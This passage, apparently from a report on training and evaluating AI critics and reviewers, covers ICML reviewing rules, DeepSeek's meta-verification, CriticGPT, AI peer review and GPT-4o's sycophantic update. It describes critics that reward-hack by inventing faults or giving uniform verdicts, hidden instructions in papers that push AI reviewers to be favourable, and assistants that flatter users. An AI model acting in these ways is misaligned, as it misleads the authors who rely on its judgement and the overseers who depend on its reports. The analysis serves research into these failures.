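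ICML found 795 such reviews by 506 people. It deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers for which 398 of these people were the reciprocal reviewers. The first version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues linked the rejected papers to all 506. According to a correction on 26 March, the other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

The rejections show that ICML enforced its rule, but not that it got rid of bad reviews. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews they flagged. Reviewers broke the strict rule even if they read a paper closely and used a model only to tidy up their comments. Three vague sentences written by hand complied with it, although ICML could penalize poor reviews separately. The rejections also punished co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the review.

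ICML probably missed most reviewers who broke the strict rule. The hidden instructions worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer without removing the phrases, and they were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the strict rule admitted to using a language model, even though the survey excluded people whom ICML had already caught. If that rate held for all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the rule, ICML missed nearly five violators for every one it caught.

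ICLR used evidence of AI writing differently. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely machine-written. The chairs considered this when judging whether the review was poor, and ICLR removes reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews. This approach is more lenient toward reviewers who used a model to improve a sound review, but it relies on busy area chairs to recognize bad reviews.

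### Using authors' rankings to find doubtful reviews

In 2026, ICML also used authors' opinions to check reviews, without asking them to rate their reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) explains that authors with several papers could rank them by quality immediately after the submission deadline. Once the reviews were in, a program called the Isotonic Mechanism adjusted the scores as little as possible to make them consistent with each author's ranking.

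Suppose an author's papers A, B, C and D receive average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author had ranked them A, C, B, D. The ranking puts C above B, although the reviewers scored B three points higher. The program minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the scores, so it gives B and C 5.5 each, a discrepancy of 1.5 points for each paper, and leaves A and D unchanged. When several of a paper's authors have submitted rankings, the program averages the paper's adjusted scores.

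Area chairs learn roughly how much a paper's review scores differ from what the author's ranking implied, but not whether the scores were higher or lower. They can then reread the reviews or ask for another one.

This gives authors much less opportunity to punish a reviewer than a direct rating would. They submit the ranking before any reviews exist, and they can't single out a reviewer because the program uses each paper's average score. They also can't use the ranking to complain that every paper deserved better, since ranking them all as equal changes nothing and moving one paper up means moving another down. The proposal to let authors rate part of a review before they see its criticisms also restricts retaliation, but those ratings would still go on an individual reviewer's record.

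The rankings can also draw attention to lenient reviews, which authors have no reason to report. In the example, an area chair who looks again at B may find that its reviewers were too generous. The method wouldn't reveal such leniency if reviewers had overrated all of the author's papers by the same amount.

An honest critic may still come under suspicion if an author sincerely overrates a paper, although the area chair decides whether the criticism is sound. Authors might also rank their papers dishonestly, for example by placing one that seems certain to be accepted below a borderline one, or by favouring a student's work. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges these risks but argues that flags give authors a weaker and less predictable incentive to cheat than adjusted scores would if they directly determined acceptance.

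A trial at ICML in 2023 suggests that authors' rankings of their own papers contain useful information. It included 1,342 authors and 2,592 papers, and the rankings did not affect decisions. For each paper, the researchers used the rankings to adjust one reviewer's score, then compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. For authors with two papers, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 2.55 to 2.17. Papers that authors ranked highest also received about twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest.

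The other reviewers' scores may share the same mistakes, as on CrowdGrader. Citations depend on publicity as well as quality, and authors may promote their favourite papers more. The trial also couldn't show whether flags lead to better reviews, since nobody acted on the rankings. ICML 2026 is the first conference where the rankings have consequences, and Su and colleagues expected to report results later in the year.

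### A randomized test of rules on language models

Kim, Deng and colleagues studied whether the choice between ICML's two rules affected reviews. The authors of 16,877 papers had agreed to the permissive rule. The researchers randomly moved a tenth of these papers to the strict rule and compared them with the rest:

| Average per paper | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
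| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. The researchers also randomly assigned one of the rules to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either, and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Those written under the permissive rule were again longer, by about 200 characters, but area chairs didn't rate them higher.

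The experiment tested the effect of the rules, which is smaller than the effect of using a language model because many reviewers broke the rules. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 59 per cent of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the strict rule and 37 per cent for papers under the permissive rule. If Pangram was right, and the rules affected reviews only through AI use, the choice of rule changed whether reviewers used AI in about 22 of every 100 reviews. The effect on those reviews would then be between four and five times as large as the differences in the table, or only about 0.05 points on the paper's score but nearly 0.4 points on the area chair's rating.

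Kim, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear rise in those ratings wouldn't show that reviews had become more accurate. A test using papers with known flaws would be more informative. They mention an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper.

Their survey, in July 2026, received 1,486 responses. Among reviewers who had used a language model, 76 per cent thought it had improved their reviews and 57 per cent felt more confident in their judgements. The area chairs' ratings give little support to the belief that reviews improved, and an earlier study found no relation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their work. The respondents also weren't typical, since 41 per cent of the reviewers who responded had won ICML's top award, compared with 25 per cent of all reviewers.

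Many people who had broken the rules, or thought they might have, blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed. Even under the permissive rule, 36.5 per cent of reviewers reported doing something it prohibited, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Of the 160 area chairs who responded, 47 per cent had used a language model in their own work, most often to polish their writing or combine the reviewers' opinions. ICML's instructions to area chairs banned all use of language models in this work, although Kim, Deng and colleagues write that area chairs had received no specific guidance.

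Respondents recommended giving reviewers fewer papers, matching them better with their expertise, and rewarding good reviews with recognition, free registration or credit towards their reputation. Some wanted people who write poor reviews to have their own papers rejected or be banned for several years. Others warned that rules ICML couldn't enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The experiment varied only the rule on language models, so it can't show who is right about rewards and penalties.

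There is better evidence that giving reviewers feedback improves their reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe a randomized study by Thakkar and colleagues of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated comments on their reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 per cent revised their reviews. The reviews became longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviewers had received feedback found them more informative. Length may again explain some of that difference, but the reviewers improved their work without a prize or the threat of a penalty.

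## Training AI critics to match reference judgements

Nobody knows the correct score for most conference papers, but experts can usually grade a proof from a mathematics competition, so a developer can reward an AI critic for matching the experts' grades. Shao and colleagues trained a critic this way for DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Developers had mostly rewarded mathematical models for correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

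### Rewarding the right score

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics. They had a language model write proofs and revise them several times, then asked experts to grade a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1. A proof that was sound overall but had minor errors or left out details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

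The critic reads a problem and a proof without seeing a correct solution. It summarises any faults it finds and then gives a score. At first, its reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the critic's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is the linear rule, which elicits the median of the critic's belief. A critic whose belief makes a proof equally likely to be perfect or worthless therefore loses no expected reward by giving it 0.5.

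Shao and colleagues point out that a critic can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it justifies that score with errors that don't exist. The imaginary crash in the file-path example was an error of this kind. With only three possible scores, a critic can also be right by luck fairly often.

### Checking the faults as well

The remedy was meta-verification. Experts graded a set of the critic's own critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The rules for grading a critique were:

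- 0 if every fault it names is invalid.
- 0.5 if some of the faults are valid and others aren't.
- 0.5 if all the faults are valid but the critique describes something inaccurately, or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults.
- 1 in all other cases. This includes a critique that names no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones.

The critic's reward then became R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. The table shows the rewards that five critiques of a proof would get if the expert had scored the proof 0.5, assuming they all follow the required layout.

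| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, with an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0.5, with a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with a real fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, with one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, with no faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third critique might earn only 0.25, because the meta-verifier could decide that a minor fault doesn't justify a score of 0 and grade the critique 0.5.

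Meta-verification discourages critics from inventing faults much more than from omitting them. A critic that finds the real error but adds a false one earns 0.5, the same as a critic that approves the flawed proof. Once a critic has named one fault that justifies the right score, naming a second can't raise its reward and may halve it if the second is wrong. The critic therefore has a reason to stop after one, although an author with three errors to fix would want to hear about all of them.

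With the new reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, but the critic predicted experts' scores no more accurately than before. This is good evidence that agreement with experts' scores is a poor measure of a critique's quality.

However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, and Shao and colleagues report no test in which experts compared critiques from before and after the change.

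Human experts did grade the proofs that the finished system produced. For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then used the critiques to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to 16 times. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The critiques evidently helped the system find and recognize good proofs, which is more persuasive evidence than the meta-verifier's own grades. But these results don't show how many of the faults named in the critiques were real.

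### Critiquing its own proofs

Shao and colleagues also trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work. After each proof, the model wrote a critique in the same format, and its reward was

R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self).

R_proof is the score that the separate critic gives the proof. R_self is a measure of how closely the model's score for its own proof matches the critic's score, multiplied by a meta-verification grade for the self-critique.

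If the critic scores a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 for admitting that the proof is worthless and naming a real fault, and nothing for claiming that it is perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, the model earns a total of 0.62 if it critiques the proof accurately and 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. It earns 1 for a correct proof that it recognizes as correct. The model's instructions also include the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

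But the model is rewarded for predicting the critic, not for admitting every mistake it has detected. Suppose it has detected a fatal error that the critic misses 60 per cent of the time. Claiming the proof is correct then earns the self-critique an average reward of 0.6, while admitting the error earns at most 0.4. Admitting it earns more reward only if the critic is more likely than not to find it. The worker in Prendergast's model has the same reason to report what the supervisor probably thinks.

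### Replacing the experts' grades

As the model's proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find and experts took longer to grade them. The researchers therefore automated the grading:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. For each critique that names a fault, the system runs several meta-verifications and accepts the critique if most of them support it.
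3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are accepted, that score becomes the proof's grade.
4. If the system finds no valid fault in any critique, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

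Many attempts can catch a fault that one attempt would probably miss. If each critique had an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting an error, 64 critiques would all miss it only about 4 per cent of the time. But more attempts won't help if the model never detects errors of that kind. The proof then gets a grade of 1, and a later critic that finds the fatal error and scores the proof 0 will get no reward. If experts occasionally checked proofs that the system had graded 1, they would reveal such errors, provided they could detect them.

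### Balancing good and bad work

Other researchers have tried to make a reward for the right verdict harder to exploit. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to judge whether solutions to mathematical problems were correct. In one training run, about 75 per cent of the solutions were wrong. The critic soon began to call nearly everything wrong, because that verdict was usually right and could be given without reading the solutions.

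Training the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions removed the incentive to give the same verdict every time, since doing so earned only half the maximum reward. In the theory of spot checks, an operator can get the same effect by paying more for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of work. A critic trained on balanced samples may still need adjusting before use, because its verdicts are calibrated to work that is flawed half the time.

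Balancing doesn't make the critic explain its verdict correctly. *Critique to Verify* still rewarded only correct verdicts, but first trained the model on example critiques. A small language model wrote the examples with access to the correct solution, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. People checked samples of 30 of these critiques and found the content accurate in 77 to 80 per cent, so about one in five gave wrong reasons for a correct verdict.

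The finished critic helped to choose between solutions. Yang and colleagues had a model answer each question 16 times and gave more weight to the answers that the critic approved. With the larger of two models, this raised accuracy from 61.8 per cent under a simple majority vote to 63.0 per cent. They also report a large gain in "honesty", which they measure by adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving nothing for declining to answer. A system can score well on this measure by declining to answer when it is unsure, even if its critic does not report what it believes.

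### Pointing to the fault

A simple rule can check a location that a critic marks, whereas checking a written explanation requires a person or another model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained critics to judge whether AI-generated images match their descriptions. If the description asks for a blue plate and the plate is green, the critic has to draw a box around the plate. The reward is the area of overlap between this box and the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that is half a width too far to the left would earn a reward of one third.

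The researchers compared this with a reward for written explanations, in which a language model decided whether the critic's explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. They trained two critics with each reward and tested their verdicts on a standard set of images:

| | Before training | Rewarded for boxes | Rewarded for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
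| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

Zhang and colleagues report practically identical accuracy for boxes and explanations, though they conclude that boxes are better. The real advantage of boxes is speed. Calculating the reward for a box took 0.021 milliseconds, about a thousandth of the time needed to judge an explanation, and each training step was about a fifth shorter.

They also argue that a fixed rule prevents reward hacking. A critic can't earn the reward for a badly placed box by arguing persuasively, but it can earn it by drawing the right box for the wrong reason, for example that the plate should be square. Some faults also have no clear location. In a later version of the training, OmniVerifier's accuracy at judging whether images showed the right number of objects rose from 0.527 to 0.710, while its accuracy on robotics tasks fell from 0.728 to 0.589. Rewarding boxes may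 have improved the judgements that depend on finding things in an image at the expense of others, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict, although the second critic's accuracy on robotics tasks fell only slightly.

### Matching the points that people made

A third approach uses critiques written by people as the reference. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) trains critics to compare two answers to a question, explain their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the better one. A critic that guesses is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence of a good critique.

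The researchers had 60,000 comparisons with a known preferred answer, but human critiques for only 12,000 of them. A large language model turned these critiques into lists of key points. They then trained one model to write such a list for any comparison, and another to decide whether a critique covered each point correctly, left it out or got it wrong. If m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number left out and e the number that are wrong, the critique's quality is

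2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong has a quality score of 6/9, or 0.67. The critic's reward is 1 plus a bonus proportional to this score if it chooses the right answer, and 0 if it chooses the wrong one.

Unlike meta-verification, this reward encourages a critic to mention everything important. But a critic gains nothing by pointing out a real weakness that the list leaves out, and the formula doesn't directly penalize an invented fault unless it contradicts a listed point.

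Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing the bonus for quality. On data like those with human critiques, the critic's accuracy in choosing the better answer fell only from 77.7 to 76.7 per cent, but the share of correct choices supported by an unreliable critique rose from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent. As with DeepSeek's critic, the accuracy of the verdicts barely reflected a large difference in the reasons behind them.

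In that test, GPT-5.5 counted a critique as unreliable if it shared no more than half of a human critic's main arguments, so the test measured much the same thing as the reward. A separate experiment with a smaller version of the critic is more convincing. Two other language models used critiques to revise their answers to mathematics, programming and general questions, and the answers improved more with EnGRICH's critiques than with those from critics trained in other ways.

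Researchers disagree about whether to reward a critic for a good explanation when its verdict is wrong. Shao and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by the reward for the explanation. Zhang and colleagues object that a critic trained this way learns nothing about locating faults until it gets the verdict right. When they trained the two skills separately, accuracy rose from 0.661 to 0.668 for one critic and from 0.671 to 0.680 for the other. Li and colleagues withhold the explanation bonus when the verdict is wrong because they think granting it would invite reward hacking.

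Both groups could be right about their own systems. Zhang and colleagues use a formula to compare boxes with a fixed reference, so a critic gains little by bluffing. Li and colleagues rely on a language model to judge prose, and requiring the right verdict limits how much a critic can gain by fooling that model.

### Judging reviewers point by point

Researchers who evaluate AI reviewers of scientific papers have mostly compared the AI's scores and decisions with those of human reviewers. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) did this for 984 papers submitted to a reviewing service for language technology. They tried five language models with five sets of instructions and compared the overall scores, which run from 1 to 5. In the best case, the correlation between AI and human scores was 0.276, close to the 0.312 between two human reviewers. The AI figure is somewhat inflated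 because the researchers compared each AI score with the nearest human score.

Even the most accurate model missed the average human score by 0.70 points, whereas giving every paper 2.5 without reading it would have missed by 0.64. Rewarding closeness to human scores, as DeepSeek did for proofs, would therefore have given this fixed answer a higher reward than any model's reviews. The models also found fewer than half of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

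A low correlation with human scores can also make an AI reviewer look worse than it is. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of only 0.15 at ICLR 2026, but the correlation between two human reviewers there was about the same, at 0.14 to 0.18. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score correctly predicted which was accepted 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the average score from AI-written reviews. However, area chairs read both the human and AI reviews before deciding. If they trusted the human ones more, the human scores would predict acceptance better even if they were no more accurate.

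For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and, for those rated above 0, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked each paper's best and worst human reviewer. The three AI reviewers used models that newer versions have since replaced.

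| Average per paper | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that were correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Significance, from 0 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Criticisms with enough evidence | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

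The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Comparing overall scores could not have revealed this difference. In their comments, the scientists also identified typical weaknesses of the AI reviewers, such as not knowing a narrow field's accepted methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and exaggerating small problems.

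The comparison probably favours the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms of each paper, whereas the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer who lists only the most important points will have a higher average than one who also mentions typing errors, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. The researchers also told the AI reviewers to support each claim with quotations, which would have helped them on evidence.

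The study also suggests that rewarding AI reviewers for matching human critics would give them no credit for correct criticisms that the humans had not made. About 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled nothing that a human reviewer had said. The scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct, compared with 84 per cent of the criticisms that a human had also made. The criticisms made only by AI reviewers were, however, somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

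Checking whether a reviewer had pointed to the right part of a paper would also not be enough. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83 per cent of the human criticisms, but made the same objection in only 46 per cent of cases. The location of a box around a green plate nearly determines the fault, but with a figure in a biology paper, one reviewer may object to missing error bars and another to the choice of colours.

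### Authors who write for the AI reviewer

An AI reviewer may match human scores on existing papers but stop matching them once authors start writing for it. Some authors hide instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to be favourable, which most conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues tested a method that current rules allow, which they call "paper laundering". They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI-written review, asked it to rewrite the paper, and had AI reviewers score the new version. The scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although nobody had done any new research.

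Hatzel and colleagues object that Baumann and colleagues' instructions didn't restrict the model to cosmetic changes and may have encouraged more fundamental ones. They ran a longer test with three sets of instructions. The strictest allowed only superficial edits, the second neither forbade nor encouraged larger changes, and the third let the model do anything to get the paper accepted, including inventing results. The model revised each paper ten times, with a new AI review each time. They also had the AI reviewer score the unedited papers repeatedly, because its scores varied by chance.

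| Change in score after ten rounds | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No guidance on larger changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

After superficial edits, 36 per cent of papers scored higher, but 27 per cent did so without any edits, so the edits helped less than the first figure suggests. Papers that human reviewers had rejected benefited most, with 42 per cent scoring higher and 19 per cent lower. Letting the model invent results was no more effective, perhaps because it seldom did so or because its additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

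Some of these gains may be deserved, because the model often clarified or reorganized a paper in ways a human reviewer might also prefer. Hatzel and colleagues didn't ask people to score the revised papers. They also used only one model for this experiment, so we don't know whether edits that raise one AI reviewer's scores would raise another's.

Most of the reward for DeepSeek's proof-writing model is an AI critic's score, so the model, like an author revising a paper for an AI reviewer, learns to write what the critic scores highly. Training gives it far more practice at this than ten rounds of editing would give an author. Shao and colleagues responded by repeatedly retraining the critic on the newest proofs, and experts found most of the final competition proofs correct. Operators of AI reviewers could likewise collect expert judgements of recent papers, including some revised with AI,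 instead of relying on agreement with experts measured before authors adapted to the reviewer.

### When experts can't agree

Experts are a much less reliable reference for research papers than for competition proofs. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge about a tenth of its submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Noisy references limit how well even a perfect critic can do. Suppose that two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.312, as in Hatzel and colleagues' data, and that reviewers' errors are independent. A critic that knew every paper's true quality would have a correlation of only √0.312, or about 0.56, with a single reviewer's score. Averaging four reviewers' scores would raise this limit to about 0.80, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that the reviewers share.

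Judging separate criticisms is easier than judging a whole paper, but experts still disagree. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86 per cent of the time, and on its significance 60 per cent of the time. Most criticisms were correct, so two people would often agree on correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, was only 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers prefer another measure, which gives 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same.

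The low figure is a problem for training a critic, however. If both scientists rejected criticisms at the same rate, these numbers imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36 per cent of the time. A meta-verifier trained on one expert's judgements would often penalise a critic for inventing a fault that another expert thought was real.

Shao and colleagues hope their approach will eventually help with research mathematics, where a proof may depend on techniques that few people know. Experts may still be able to confirm a specific error that a critic names, but being sure that a proof deserves a score of 1 is much harder.

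## Training AI critics on how recipients respond

A developer without reliable expert grades can reward a critic for how people or models respond to its critiques. An independent judge can rate each critique, the author of the criticised work can rate it, or the developer can check whether the work improves after revision. These signals can disagree about the same comment. If a critic correctly points out a security hole in a file-path check, a security engineer will rate the comment highly, but the author may resent it and rate it poorly. If the author then fails to fix the hole, a reward for improvement will be zero.

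### Human judges who know where the flaw is

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, described models that point out errors in summaries of stories and articles. The researchers trained these models to imitate critiques written by people, without reinforcement learning. People also labelled the models' critiques as helpful or unhelpful. The researchers trained the models to predict those labels and used the predictions to pick the best critiques.

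People who could see the model's suggestions found about 50 per cent more faults, but they might have accepted false suggestions. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and to describe it. Other people found the flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without. The summary writers judged 71 per cent of the criticisms made with help valid, and 73 per cent of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

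For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws in training as well as testing:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description, and rates whether each mentions the planted bug and how good it is overall.
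4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and its predictions serve as the critic's reward.

The contractor knows the fault as well as its author would, but has no reason to deny it. That makes the ratings more consistent. When contractors had no description of a known bug, they often disagreed about which critique of ordinary code was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse in automated tests.

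However, training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker whose employer measures only some tasks similarly neglects the others.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons on code with natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. They preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's at the same rate, which OpenAI attributes partly to fewer quibbles and invented problems. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical review, but its critiques contained quibbles and invented bugs much more often than theirs.

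Among the models McAleese and colleagues tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's claims were more often right, but its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's.

The researchers therefore added a search that produces 28 critiques of the same code and chooses the one with the highest value of

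predicted rating + k × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a rating of 0.4 and criticises five. If k is 0.1, the first critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. If k is 0.3, the second scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can adjust k without retraining the critic, but the researchers didn't know which balance between completeness and invented bugs would be most useful to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the search, with fewer invented bugs for about the same completeness.

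A critique that raters like may not help them reach the right verdict. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

In another, more encouraging test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic named a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had objected to. Persuasive but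 false critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

Newer systems check more of their claims before anyone reads them. The AI reviewer at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) could run code and search the literature, and it checked each review for unsupported statements before revising it. Such checks can remove false claims without removing true ones. But accuracy and usefulness still don't always go together. The AI reviewers that Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested raised more important points than the best human reviewers but were wrong more often.

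### Why users' approval rewards praise

A chat assistant acts as a reviewer when a user asks it what is wrong with their essay or business plan. If the user then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the click is a back-evaluation. A developer who trains on these clicks rewards the assistant for pleasing the person it criticised.

The harm this does depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a developer gives users' approval a weight of w and an accuracy check a weight of 1 − w. An honest critique scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest critique's reward is 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering critique earns a higher reward once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A developer could raise w several times while the honest critique still earns more, then reverse the ranking with one more small increase. Compliments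 that raise approval without changing the accuracy score increase the reward at any w above zero.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

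OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

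This resembles the threshold crossing in the example, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The assessment doesn't describe retraining the model without the clicks, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness, because they judged the model partly by the same kind of user approval that had helped to train it. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their clicks and preferences. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. DeepSeek had a similar problem when it used one meta-verifier both to train its model and to judge whether the training had worked.

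OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later should help when bad advice has visible consequences. For example, someone whose business plan fails after an assistant praised it may think less of the assistant a year later. But a user who never learns why a publisher rejected their novel may remain grateful for the assistant's praise.

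### Feedback on a user's own work

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI assistants' feedback on a text changes with what the user says about it. The assistants were more positive about the same text when users said they had written or liked it than when users said they disliked it.

Those models are now old, and more recent evidence on praise doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often newer models praised users' answers excessively. On moral reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9 per cent of responses, GPT-5.4 in 53.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7 per cent. Claude's rate was only 1.3 per cent on economics questions and 0.3 per cent on chemistry questions. The paper didn't test answers that users attributed to someone else, so the models may have overpraised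 other people's answers just as often.

Most of the excessive praise was for the answer, not for the user's intelligence or effort. Users can easily ignore "You must be so smart", but they may believe an assistant that calls a mediocre argument strong and nuanced. The pattern across subjects is also plausible, because a developer can use an answer key to penalize praise for a wrong answer in chemistry, but not in ethics. However, it is also harder to say how much praise a moral argument deserves, so the measurements in ethics are less certain.

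### Authors' ratings of AI reviews

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports what authors and reviewers at the AAAI conference thought of AI-written reviews. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, in addition to human reviews. Participants could then rate their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The survey received 5,834 responses, 3,075 of them from authors.

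The table shows how the AI reviews' average ratings differed from those of human reviews on eight of the nine questions. A positive figure means that respondents thought the AI reviews were better.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
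| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
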